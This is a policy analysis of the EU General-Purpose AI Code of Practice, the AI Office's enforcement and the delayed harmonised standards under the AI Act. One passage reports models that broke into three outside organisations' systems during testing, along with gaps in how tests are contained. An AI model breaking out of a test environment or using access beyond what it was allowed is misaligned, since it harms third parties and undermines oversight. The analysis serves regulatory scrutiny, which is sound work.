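The clauses in the middle column mostly concern documents and dates, and an official could check several of them in an afternoon. The right-hand column contains most of what determines whether a dangerous model gets released.

Much of what the Code requires of model evaluation depends on the terms "state of the art" and "appropriate". Samwald and colleagues define "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", and best practice as what providers of these models accept as the best methods at the time. Copying a competitor's tests is therefore not enough, even if every competitor uses them. However, the Code does not list the methods that currently qualify. "Appropriate" means suitable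 and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, so the company has to argue from the purpose of each clause.

The Code partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to record why they chose a method and to show those records to the AI Office on request. They may use a less advanced method if it conclusively rules out the risk, and the recitals allow them to rely on international standards that cover the same matters.

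A more exact Code would have risked going out of date. If the drafters had set the number of attempts at five in July 2025, companies could have kept using five after attackers were routinely running hundreds. The chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting groups expected the AI Office to fill in the details, and in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu they called for continuing guidance on how to comply as the technology develops. In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. That description is fair, because without the chapter developers would have had only the single sentence on evaluation in Article 55.

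### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha and Pleias. The list was longer in February, when *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), an issue of a compliance newsletter, counted 29 signatories. The Commission does not explain the difference.

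xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. When it announced this in July 2025, it described other parts of the Act and the Code as harmful to innovation and criticised the copyright rules as overreach.

Meta refused to sign the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the AI Act. The right-hand column of the table partly supports the complaint about uncertainty, although a company that relies on Article 55 alone faces even more of it. External evaluation is probably the best example for the complaint about scope, because none of the four duties in Article 55 mentions outside evaluators and recital 114 treats external testing as one option. The Commission, however, regards involving outsiders as part of the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

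DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, three of the leading Chinese developers, are also missing from the list. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) compared the practices of eight developers, including these three, with the Code's clauses on evaluators and resources. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (through Google) had signed the whole Code, and xAI had signed the chapter that contains these clauses, so half of the eight had accepted them. *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), also from the Institute, made a similar comparison for elicitation. The practices it recorded included flexible limits on how much text a model could generate in cyber tests, and CBRN results based on five attempts. These are examples of elicitation, but they do not establish whether five attempts match what an attacker would do.

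Few signatories have to carry out the evaluations. The chairs wrote the chapter assuming that the systemic-risk duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, and they warned that the compute threshold might soon cover too many models. If the threshold stays where it is, the chapter will increasingly apply to companies it was not written for. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in their Model Reports and ask the AI Office for help with external evaluation.

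### What needed explaining

The AI Office chairs a Signatory Taskforce, where signatories discuss how to apply the Code. The taskforce first met on 30 January 2026. In March it discussed forecasts of risk tiers and the risk of harmful manipulation.

The Code requires a company to estimate in its Framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. The company may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and may use forecasts made jointly with other providers. The Code does not set a minimum level of confidence or a way to score forecasts afterwards, so a company could give a range wide enough that it is unlikely to be wrong.

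Harmful manipulation is difficult for another reason. A tester can check directly whether a model has broken into a simulated network, but has to extrapolate from small experiments to judge whether it could shift the beliefs of a large population. The company still needs measurable tiers for this risk. It can define them by capability, such as how far a conversation with the model moves people's opinions in a trial, but it then has to explain how that effect relates to harm in society.

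At the Taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, participants discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. In such a clause, a company reserves the right to change its safety approach if competitors release increasingly capable and possibly unsafe models, on the grounds that its own model would then add little to the danger. The Code forbids companies to proceed with a model whose risks are unacceptable, but it lets them write the criteria for what is acceptable, and a marginal-risk clause uses that freedom. The AI Office said companies should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with suitable safeguards. This guidance limits that freedom, but someone still has to decide which circumstances are exceptional.

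The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for risk within a company. It analyses the wording, context and purpose of each measure, compares the measures with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and bases recommendations on the results. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it finds most in need of clarification, and provides a detailed checklist.

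This is a little surprising, because Measure 8.1 is already one of the most detailed parts of the chapter. It divides responsibility into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance, and describes an arrangement that satisfies the measure. For example, an executive who monitors risk may not also run research or product development. Measures 8.2 and 8.3, on resources and a healthy risk culture, are much less specific. Companies apparently need most help where the Code requires something specific that has to fit an existing organisation. Adding detail to the evaluation clauses could likewise raise new questions of interpretation while settling others.

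External evaluation has received the most attention. In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports that the experts responded positively overall, though they raised some concerns and made suggestions about how to score financial and managerial independence. If the AI Office adopts such a system, a signatory could find out before a test whether its evaluator is likely to qualify.

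The next workshop, in January 2027, will deal with embedded evaluations, in which outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. The AI Office has asked how long such access should last, which internal records it should include, and when a company may delay or redact the findings. Appendix 3.5 does not mention embedded evaluation. But if it becomes the accepted forefront of the field, the AI Office could argue that the words "at least state-of-the-art" already require it. Signatories would then face a considerably heavier requirement with no change to the text.

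The AI Office can clarify the Code in this way, but if the text itself changes, the European Commission invites signatories to sign the new version. So far the Office's public guidance has dealt mainly with who may test and who is responsible. It has not set a minimum for elicitation, so the signatory with five attempts still has to work out the answer from its own scenario.

### The first requests for information

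At the end of July 2026, just before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, OpenAI published an account of how its safety and transparency work matches the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The AI Office made its first formal requests for information on 24 August, covering cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

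The "Simple request for information" was more demanding than its title suggests, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. The AI Office expected companies to have checked whether their models were general-purpose and posed systemic risk, drafted their documentation, and appointed a representative where necessary. It also expected them to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in some other way. If Mätzler describes this correctly, the AI Office also measures companies that rejected the Code, such as Meta, against it.

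In October the AI Office sent further requests to OpenAI, about the Hugging Face break-in, and to Anthropic, about models that had gained access to three outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The Safety and Security chapter covers all three. The Scientific Panel contributed some of the questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

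These incidents exposed a gap in the evaluation clauses. Appendix 3 tells testers to give a model strong tools and to test versions with few safeguards, which makes the results more reliable but an escape more dangerous. It does not tell them how to stop the model from attacking other people's systems during the test. The Code does call for sandboxes (isolated environments for running a model), but in a clause on preventing a model from copying itself elsewhere. A company could also infer a duty to contain its tests from the general requirement to keep risks acceptable during development, but given what happened in the summer, an explicit clause would be better.

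Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers contest whether the AI Act covers the incidents, since both sets happened during testing and the Act exempts research. But people familiar with the matter think the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Stanciuc also reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December, and that formal investigations could open that month or in January.

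The Code explicitly covers the whole life of a model, including development before release, but it cannot extend the Act. It gives a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model as an example of a reason to update the Model Report for a model already on the market. The AI Office could therefore ask whether OpenAI and Anthropic reassessed their released models after the break-ins, even if the models that broke out were still exempt as research.

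## How European harmonised standards are made and how long the AI Act's have taken

To get a harmonised standard for the duties in Article 55, the Commission would have to start a procedure that CEN and CENELEC have completed only once for the AI Act. The resulting standard, which covers quality management for providers of high-risk AI systems, took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request to its citation in the Official Journal. The procedure is much the same for every subject, so the high-risk standards are the best available guide to how long a standard for general-purpose models might take.

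### The request and its acceptance

Each year the Commission sets out its priorities for standards in the Annual Union Work Programme, which is the basis for its standardisation requests. The draft programme for 2026 had 34 actions across all areas of EU policy. CEN-CENELEC's *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a set of training slides for officers of technical committees, describes the next steps. The Commission drafts a request and consults stakeholders. Meanwhile, CEN and CENELEC set up a temporary group of national delegates, experts and stakeholder organisations, which checks the draft for anything that could make the work unfeasible, such as a short deadline or a lack of resources. CEN and CENELEC need to negotiate at this stage because the finished request is a formal decision of the Commission.

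The request lists the standards, specifies what each must contain, and sets a deadline and an expiry date. CEN and CENELEC can accept or refuse it, but they can't attach conditions, such as Commission funding or a later deadline. EU grants are available, but an agency awards them separately in three calls a year, so the standards bodies may have to accept the request before they know whether they will get the money.

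If the list or the dates turn out to be wrong, only a new request can change them, which CEN-CENELEC warns is "not a quick exercise". CEN and CENELEC also have no legal basis for offering standards under an expired request, so a standard they finished a month after it expired could not be cited without a new one.

### Drafting in JTC 21

Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies and draft the text in working groups. They work by consensus, which here means general agreement without sustained opposition on important points, so a few determined experts can hold up a clause for a long time.

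European Commission officials attend the meetings as observers. The Commission told the European Ombudsman in February 2026 that they comment on drafts and help the experts understand the law, but do not vote or write any of the text. Seven officials had this role in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office's unit for regulation and compliance. They are meant to catch early any faults that would lead the Commission to reject the finished standard.

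JTC 21 also has to prepare an annex that matches individual clauses of the standard to the legal requirements they cover. The annex shows the intended scope of the presumption of conformity. A standard can leave out some requirements, as long as the annex accurately identifies the ones the standard covers.

Outsiders see little of this stage. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers who want details of a draft to their national standards body, because all ongoing projects are confidential. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that the Commission tolerated too much secrecy in a process whose results have legal force. The Court of Justice had ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission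 replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that the ruling therefore does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records no maladministration but suggests how the Commission could push the standards bodies to be more open. For now, people outside the process usually get their first proper look at a standard during the public enquiry.

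### Enquiry, vote and publication

When JTC 21 completes a draft, CEN and CENELEC send it for enquiry to their national members, which collect comments in their own countries. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on quality management on 20 February 2026 and accepted comments until 20 April, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Anyone with an interest can comment, including companies that have no expert in JTC 21.

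The national members also say whether they approve of the draft. JTC 21 then works through the comments and revises the text, which can take a long time if countries want incompatible changes. Ordinarily, the members then hold a formal vote on the revised text. If it passes, CEN and CENELEC publish the standard and their members adopt it as a national standard.

### Assessment and citation

The Commission then checks whether the standard meets the request and covers the legal requirements listed in its annex. For some laws it pays outside consultants to do this, but for the AI Act it decided to use its own staff. They work from a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should avoid interpreting the law and be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible and give objectively verifiable results.

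Another item on the checklist is that requirements should apply to the product, not to the competence or resources of its maker. Taken literally, this would rule out a quality management standard, because such a standard covers how a company organises its work. The Commission has cited one anyway, so it evidently makes allowances where the law itself regulates the company. Article 55 also places duties on the provider, so a standard for general-purpose models would need similar flexibility.

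The Commission tried out the checklist in February 2025, when about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the relationships between the standards, and the structure and scope of the drafts. CEN and CENELEC then had about two months left to deliver the standards.

If a standard passes the assessment, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal and the presumption of conformity begins. A member state or the European Parliament can still formally object that the standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

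### The 2023 request and its replacement

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its first request for AI standards, M/593, on 22 May 2023. It covered ten topics:

- risk management
- governance and quality of datasets
- record-keeping through automatic logs
- transparency and information for users
- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- quality management, including monitoring after release
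- conformity assessment, which is the procedure for checking that a system meets the rules

The Commission requested the standards from CEN and CENELEC before the AI Act existed, basing the request on its 2021 proposal for the Act. The EU published the final Act only in July 2024. The two bodies were supposed to deliver by April 2025, but in September 2024 they reported significant delays.

On 23 June 2025 the Commission repealed M/593 and issued a new request, M/613 (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request*, 2025). M/613 kept the ten topics, aligned the requirements with the final Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025. The Commission justified the extra time by describing the subject as "technically complex and novel", but the new deadline was only ten weeks away. CEN and CENELEC missed it too. By mid-October they were aiming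 for the end of 2026, so neither side is likely to have taken the August date very seriously.

M/613 also defines "state of the art" as a developed stage of technical capability that is "accepted as good practice in technology". The Code of Practice sets a higher bar, defining it as going beyond best practice. If the Commission reused the M/613 definition for general-purpose models, a provider might be able to meet the standard with tests that would be dated under the Code.

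### The October 2025 measures

CEN and CENELEC responded to the delays with what they called an exceptional package of measures, which their technical boards adopted at a meeting on 14 to 16 October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes two changes to the procedure. First, the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive "for information and final comments". Second, a standard with a positive enquiry result could go straight to publication without a formal vote, and JTC 21 would address the enquiry comments in the next version.

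The drafting group reduces the influence of everyone who is not in it. A trade union or small company that had spent two years in a working group could find that others had settled the final wording and that it had one chance to comment. Skipping the vote could also leave known flaws in the published standard. If a consumer group noticed during the enquiry that an accuracy test missed errors affecting one group of users, JTC 21 could correct the test before the vote under the ordinary procedure. Under the accelerated procedure, it would publish the flawed version and correct the next one. Until then, companies could use the flawed version and, if the Commission cited it, benefit from the presumption of conformity.

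CEN and CENELEC defended the package as temporary and as a balance between speed and inclusiveness. They pointed out that they had consulted the stakeholder organisations the EU funds to take part in standardisation, that every draft would still go to public enquiry, and that work on the next version would begin immediately after publication. The public enquiry is a weaker safeguard than they suggest, because commenting is much less useful to people if their comments cannot change the text. But national members can still reject a bad draft at the enquiry stage, and the Commission can still refuse to cite the standard.

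### EN 18286, the first result

The first standard to come out of the process was EN 18286, on quality management. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, which is the set of written procedures and responsibilities a company uses to make sure its products meet the rules. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life cycle, in any sector.

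CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Official Journal cited it on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). A week later, the European Parliament's research service said all the other standards were still under development.

| Milestone | Date | Months since the first request |
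|---|---|---|
| First request (M/593) | 22 May 2023 | 0 |
| Original deadline | April 2025 | 23 |
| Replacement request (M/613) | 23 June 2025 | 25 |
| Revised deadline | 31 August 2025 | 27 |
| Draft of EN 18286 for enquiry | October 2025 | 29 |
| Adoption of EN 18286 | 12 July 2026 | 38 |
| Citation of EN 18286 | 14 October 2026 | 41 |

The quickest of the ten topics took about 38 months to go from the request to an adopted standard, compared with the 23 months the Commission had originally allowed for all ten. Citation in the Official Journal took another three months. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in December 2026 and the work went at the same pace, the Official Journal would cite it in about May 2030. That forecast could easily be too optimistic, because it is based on only one case, and the other nine topics have taken longer.

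EN 18286 also can't show whether the small drafting group works. When CEN and CENELEC announced the measures, they said they would launch the enquiry on EN 18286 in the coming weeks, so it was probably not among the six drafts that needed help.

The remaining standards must also be adopted by 28 February 2027, when M/613 expires. EN 18286 took about nine months to go from enquiry draft to adoption. At that pace, a draft that had not reached the enquiry by the end of May 2026 would be too late. To cite a later standard, the Commission would have to extend the date with a new request, as it did in 2025.

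### How late standards postponed the high-risk duties

Most of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2027. Harmonised standards were supposed to tell companies in advance how to meet these duties. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust. Without a standard, a company that sells software for screening job applicants has to work out for itself what that means.

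The missed deadline met one of the conditions for common specifications, the Commission's own substitute for late standards. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission expressed concern about the delays but said it had no plans to use common specifications. It was considering guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards proved inadequate.

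Instead, the EU postponed the high-risk duties. The Commission proposed linking their start to the availability of standards or other support. The final law, the AI Omnibus, delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The EU published the law on 24 July 2026, nine days before the first of these duties would have begun. Its second recital lists the delayed preparation of standards among the lessons from the Act's first years.

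The only standard that the Official Journal has cited therefore supports a duty that does not apply yet. The new dates do not leave much time for other standards. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation, so another standard moving at that speed would have to be ready for enquiry by about December 2026 to be cited when the first high-risk duties begin. Companies also need time to put a standard into practice after it appears.

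The duties on general-purpose models could apply without a standard, and they took effect three weeks after the Commission published the Code. When the standards for the high-risk duties were not ready on time, the EU had nothing comparable to the Code to offer companies.

### Why it took so long

Part of the delay arose because the Commission requested standards before the law was finished. For almost 14 months after the first request, JTC 21 was drafting standards for a law whose wording could still change. The Commission then took another 11 months to replace the request with one that reflected the final Act. These two periods cover about 25 of the 29 months between the first request and the draft of EN 18286 being ready for enquiry, but the changing law probably explains much less than 25 months of delay, because the ten topics stayed the same throughout and the experts could read the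 final Act from July 2024 without waiting for the new request. A request for general-purpose models would avoid most of this problem, unless the legislators reopened that chapter as well.

CEN and CENELEC can save time by adopting international standards in full, under agreements with the international standards bodies. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on AI management systems, appeared in December 2023, seven months after the request. But the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that this standard was not fully aligned with the Act, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. The Commission later concluded that the standard and the Act had "foundational differences" in their concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty that affects an organisation, while the AI Act defines it as the probability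 of harm combined with its severity. A company could manage the first kind of risk very well and still sell a system that discriminates against job applicants.

The Commission's objection was therefore reasonable, but it meant that JTC 21 had to write its own standard. This probably best explains why even the quality management standard took so long, though companies have had such standards for decades.

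The novelty of the field matters more for the other topics. It is much easier to agree that a company should keep records of its tests than to agree on how accurate a system for screening job applicants has to be, or how to measure that. The standard on company procedures was finished first and those on accuracy and robustness are still missing, which fits this explanation. If novelty is a large part of the problem, a standard for testing the most advanced models would be even harder to agree on.

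The evidence for a shortage of experts is less direct. When CEN and CENELEC needed to finish six drafts quickly, they turned to a small group of people who were already active, even though they describe participation in JTC 21 as the widest ever in European AI standardisation. There may be plenty of experts who can comment on a draft but very few with the time and knowledge to write one. The European Commission has tried to help through a fellowship programme that has paid over €7 million to more than 900 European experts on digital standards of all kinds. That averages less than €8,000 each, which pays for little of a specialist's time. The standards bodies can also use some of their Commission grants to subcontract experts.

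The consensus rules probably made all of this slower, because people with different interests had to settle every unclear passage in the law and every disagreement about method. CEN and CENELEC seem to have thought so too, since both of the October measures reduce the number of people who have to agree. The timeline for EN 18286 suggests that the drafting group matters more than skipping the vote. The draft took 29 months, while the stage between the enquiry draft and adoption, which is the only one that skipping the vote can shorten, took nine months.

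## Why no standard for general-purpose models has been requested

The European Commission has asked for AI standards twice, and both requests cover only high-risk systems. In 2025 it decided to see how the Code of Practice works before asking for a standard on general-purpose models. The AI Act probably allows the Commission to wait, but a standard requested in 2027 might not take legal effect before 2030.

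### No request, draft or project so far

The public would learn of a new request several months before the European Commission adopted it. EU law obliges the Commission to announce draft requests, and stakeholders then have four weeks to comment. On 25 June 2026 the Commission's *Notification system*, a web page that lists these drafts, had two entries on AI. They dated from December 2022 and January 2025, and each became a formal request (M/593 and M/613) a little over five months later. In October 2026 the European Parliament's research service confirmed that there was still no request for general-purpose models.

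The planning documents don't point to one either. CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the final version of the Commission's annual work programme for standards, which has 43 actions and lists AI first among its five priorities. Their announcement describes JTC 21's work only as making AI safe, transparent and trustworthy. The December edition of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) goes through the committee's projects one by one. They range from risk management to computer vision and the skills of AI ethicists, and none deals with the duties on general-purpose models.

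Before requesting a standard, the Commission must consult the AI Board and stakeholders, including the Act's advisory forum. According to Uuk, the forum elected its co-chairs and adopted its rules of procedure only on 16 November 2026. A proper consultation would therefore have been awkward before then.

### What Article 40(2) requires

Under Article 40(2) of the AI Act, as reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, the Commission "shall issue, without undue delay, standardisation requests covering all requirements" for high-risk systems "and, as applicable," the obligations on general-purpose models.

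If "as applicable" means "if and when the Commission considers it appropriate", the Commission can wait as long as it likes. The rest of the sentence gives this reading some support, because it requires requests covering "all" the high-risk requirements but omits "all" for general-purpose models.

But a lawyer could also read the sentence against the Commission. "Without undue delay" comes before both kinds of request, so grammatically it applies to both. "As applicable" also appears in Article 40(1), where it only makes clear that a general-purpose model benefits from a presumption about its own obligations and not about the high-risk requirements. It doesn't give anyone a choice there. If the phrase means the same in Article 40(2), the Commission has to make both kinds of request without undue delay.

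Even then, a delay with a good reason is not "undue". Providers of general-purpose models may rely on a code until a standard is published, so the legislators must have expected a period without a standard. The Commission can argue that it makes sense to try out the Code during that period. It is therefore probably within its rights for now on either reading, though this argument gets weaker every year. A member state or the European Parliament could sue the Commission for failing to act, but the wording is so loose that they would struggle to show it had missed a clear deadline.

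The EU's legislators had a chance to settle the point when they amended Article 40(2) in July 2026 through the AI Omnibus. They added a duty to request standards, again "without undue delay", but only to help companies that must comply with both the high-risk rules and the EU's product laws. A maker of AI-based medical devices, for example, could then avoid testing and documenting the same thing twice. The amendment leaves out general-purpose models. The Commission can take this omission as acceptance of its approach, although it is weak evidence.

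The new duty also adds to the standards bodies' workload. Under Recital 21 of the Omnibus, the new standards are expected to build on harmonised standards already cited in the Official Journal, and so far there is only one. JTC 21 will probably have to finish the late high-risk standards before it can do much of this work, and a standard for general-purpose models would compete with both for the committee's time.

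Article 40(2) also requires the Commission's request to ask for work on developing general-purpose models in an energy-efficient way, and "as applicable" does not qualify this requirement. None of the ten topics the Commission lists for its current request covers this work, which suggests that the Commission reads the article fairly loosely.

### The decision to try the Code first

In *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (10 November 2025), Bertuzzi reported that the Commission would use the Code as a testing ground and start work on standards only after feedback from the Code's implementation. Bertuzzi warned that companies might have no legal certainty until at least 2030, and that changes in technology and law could make the standards less relevant.

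Torchio and Goodger (2025) had already used the phrase "testing ground" in September, in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the think tank European Policy Centre. But they also described the Code as a stopgap while CEN and CENELEC developed the technical standards, which they expected to take up to three years. Nobody had asked CEN and CENELEC to develop standards for general-purpose models.

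It is unclear how much feedback the Commission wants. The AI Office has been able to demand companies' test records only since August 2026. The next review of the Code, which Torchio and Goodger expect by 2027 at the latest, would be a natural time to decide. The Commission also had other priorities for 2026, including procedural rules for general-purpose models and the AI Office's role in market surveillance, according to MLex's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.

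### The pause on new projects

In principle, European standards bodies can start work on a standard without a request from the Commission. A national member could propose a voluntary standard on model evaluation, JTC 21 could draft it, and the Commission could later ask for a harmonised version.

On 30 September 2025, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed registering all proposals not directly linked to M/593 and its amendment, according to ETUC's November newsletter. The board accepted that some of these proposals met a market need, but it wanted JTC 21 to finish the high-risk standards first. Some working group experts raised concerns about this decision and about the October measures to speed up drafting. JTC 21's chair responded with an implementation plan meant to take those concerns into account.

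The pause on new work lasts until the requested standards have been through public enquiry and, in practice, until the responsible working group has dealt with the comments. CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced that the pause is over, and the state of the drafts suggests that it isn't. ETUC reported in December 2025 that the drafts on human oversight, accuracy, robustness and conformity assessment were due to go to enquiry in early 2026. The standards on datasets and bias did not yet have working drafts. The Commission had also found so much to improve in the cybersecurity draft that the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite. In October 2026 every requested standard except EN 18286 was still under development.

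Read literally, the pause would also cover a new Commission request for general-purpose models, because that request would not be linked to M/593. This is unlikely to be a serious obstacle, since CEN and CENELEC can lift the pause whenever they want. They would be more likely to ask for a late deadline when consulted on the draft request.

### Whether the Commission is right to wait

The Commission argues that practice should come before a standard. The AI Office has only recently begun to question companies about how they test their models. After another year or two of Model Reports, it should know which tests companies run for cyber offence, where their results conflict, and which clauses cause problems. CEN and CENELEC could then base a standard on methods that had worked. The Commission did the opposite with M/593, which it issued before the law was finished.

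A committee could probably turn much of the checklist in the European Commission's report on Commitment 8 into clauses of a standard. Evaluation is at an earlier stage, because the AI Office is still working out who qualifies as an external evaluator and how embedded evaluations should work. If JTC 21 set an answer now and it proved wrong, companies could follow it and still receive a presumption of conformity until someone corrected the standard or the Commission withdrew the citation.

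CEN and CENELEC are putting off new work because JTC 21 can't finish the work it already has. At the committee's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, Commission representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, according to ETUC. Around 200 people had registered for that meeting, so the committee apparently has enough participants but too few who can write technical clauses. A request for general-purpose models would require some of the specialists in robustness and cybersecurity who are already working on two of the drafts the EU is waiting for.

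No one prominent has argued for an early request. Most of the leading Western developers have signed the Code, and they can't yet tell whether a standard would demand more of them. Bertuzzi comes closest, warning that companies could be in legal limbo for years. The European Commission promotes harmonised standards for high-risk systems on the grounds that they give legal certainty and reduce the risk of legal challenges. Standards for general-purpose models would have the same benefits, which matter more now that the Commission can fine a provider over a test that the Code describes only in general terms. But a standard would help only to the extent that it was more precise than the Code.

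The long lead time is a better reason to start early than to wait. A request does not fix the text of a standard. The enquiry draft of EN 18286 alone took 29 months, so a committee that started in 2027 could still use much of what the AI Office learned in 2028 and 2029. If the Commission waits until the methods have settled, three years of drafting will still lie ahead, some of which could have been done in the meantime. The Commission does need to know roughly which standards it wants before it makes a request, though, because the list in a request is hard to change later.

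An early request would also let the Commission adopt common specifications sooner, because it can't adopt them until a request has failed. If it made a request in 2027 with a deadline in 2029, and CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, it could then write the rules itself. For now, its main alternative is the "common rules" in Article 56(9), which it could use only after declaring the Code inadequate. However, the Commission did not turn to common specifications even when the high-risk standards were late, which weakens this argument for an early request.

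It therefore seems reasonable to wait until August 2027, when the AI Office will have a full year of enforcement experience, before requesting a standard. A much longer wait would be hard to justify, because drafting takes long enough for JTC 21 to take later lessons into account.

### When a standard could exist

If the Commission published a draft request in January 2027 and moved as fast as it did with the earlier two, it would adopt the request in about June. If it first waited for a full year of enforcement, adoption in December 2027 would be more realistic.

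EN 18286 took 38 months from request to adoption, but only 24 of those came after the EU published the final Act. The fast case uses 24 months, assuming that work done before the law was final was mostly wasted. This is optimistic, since JTC 21 already had some work to build on in July 2024. The slow case uses six years, the average for European standards in general according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

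All three cases allow three months for the Commission's assessment, as with EN 18286.

| Case | Request | Drafting | Citation in the Official Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | June 2027 | 24 months | September 2029 |
| Same pace as EN 18286 | June 2027 | 38 months | November 2030 |
| Slow | December 2027 | 72 months | March 2034 |

The middle case fits Bertuzzi's "at least 2030". The true date is more likely to be after that than before it, because EN 18286 was probably one of the easier standards to write. The fast case also requires JTC 21 to have enough experts free by mid-2027. Three months may be too short for the assessment if the Commission finds as much to improve as it did in the cybersecurity draft.

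In October 2026 the Commission proposed replacing the regulation that governs European standards. The proposal aims to cut the average time from six years to four, which would bring the slow case forward to March 2032. Adach (2026) welcomed it on behalf of the industry group OpenForum Europe in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. According to The Brussels Times, the proposal would also let companies use interim results to support their claims of conformity, and let other standards organisations contribute. A provider might then get some legal benefit from a part of the standard that was finished early. But the Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the proposal, and if the Commission waited for that before making its request, the delay could use up much of the time saved.

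## Whether tests for dangerous capabilities can be written as a standard

A committee could write a standard on how companies plan, run and record their model evaluations, and it could probably start now. Specifying the tests themselves is much harder. Even if JTC 21 chose good tests, the most capable models might well be passing all of them before the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal.

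### What a harmonised standard has to offer

Someone outside the provider must be able to check whether it followed the standard. Another competent team must also get the same result when it repeats the tests. Otherwise the AI Office and the provider could both follow the standard and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

A standard's content must also stay valid until the next revision, because providers who followed an outdated test would still be presumed to conform for as long as the standard remained cited.

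A standard for bicycle helmets meets all of these conditions. It can specify how fast the helmet hits a steel block and how much shock may reach the head inside, and any laboratory with the equipment can repeat the test. The same test can be used for decades because human heads don't change.

Compliance with a standard for model evaluation is fairly easy to check. If the standard requires 50 attempts at each task, an official can count them in the test records. Making the tests repeatable is harder, and keeping them valid is harder still.

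### What the well-known benchmarks cover

A standard could start with the tests that companies already use. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how useful these would be to a regulator. They took 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks and sorted them by the 13 capabilities and nine propensities that the Code lists as possible sources of systemic risk. The largest benchmark was MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects.

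A language model sorted the nearly 200,000 questions because there were too many for people to read. The researchers first compared three models with human experts on a sample of 597 questions and picked the best one. Its agreement with the experts, after allowing for chance, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

In the average benchmark, 61.6 percent of the relevant questions tested whether a model makes things up, and 31.2 percent tested whether it performs reliably. A question could count under more than one heading. Only 31 questions in the collection dealt with offensive cyber capabilities, and 17 with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. None dealt with evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, or automated AI research.

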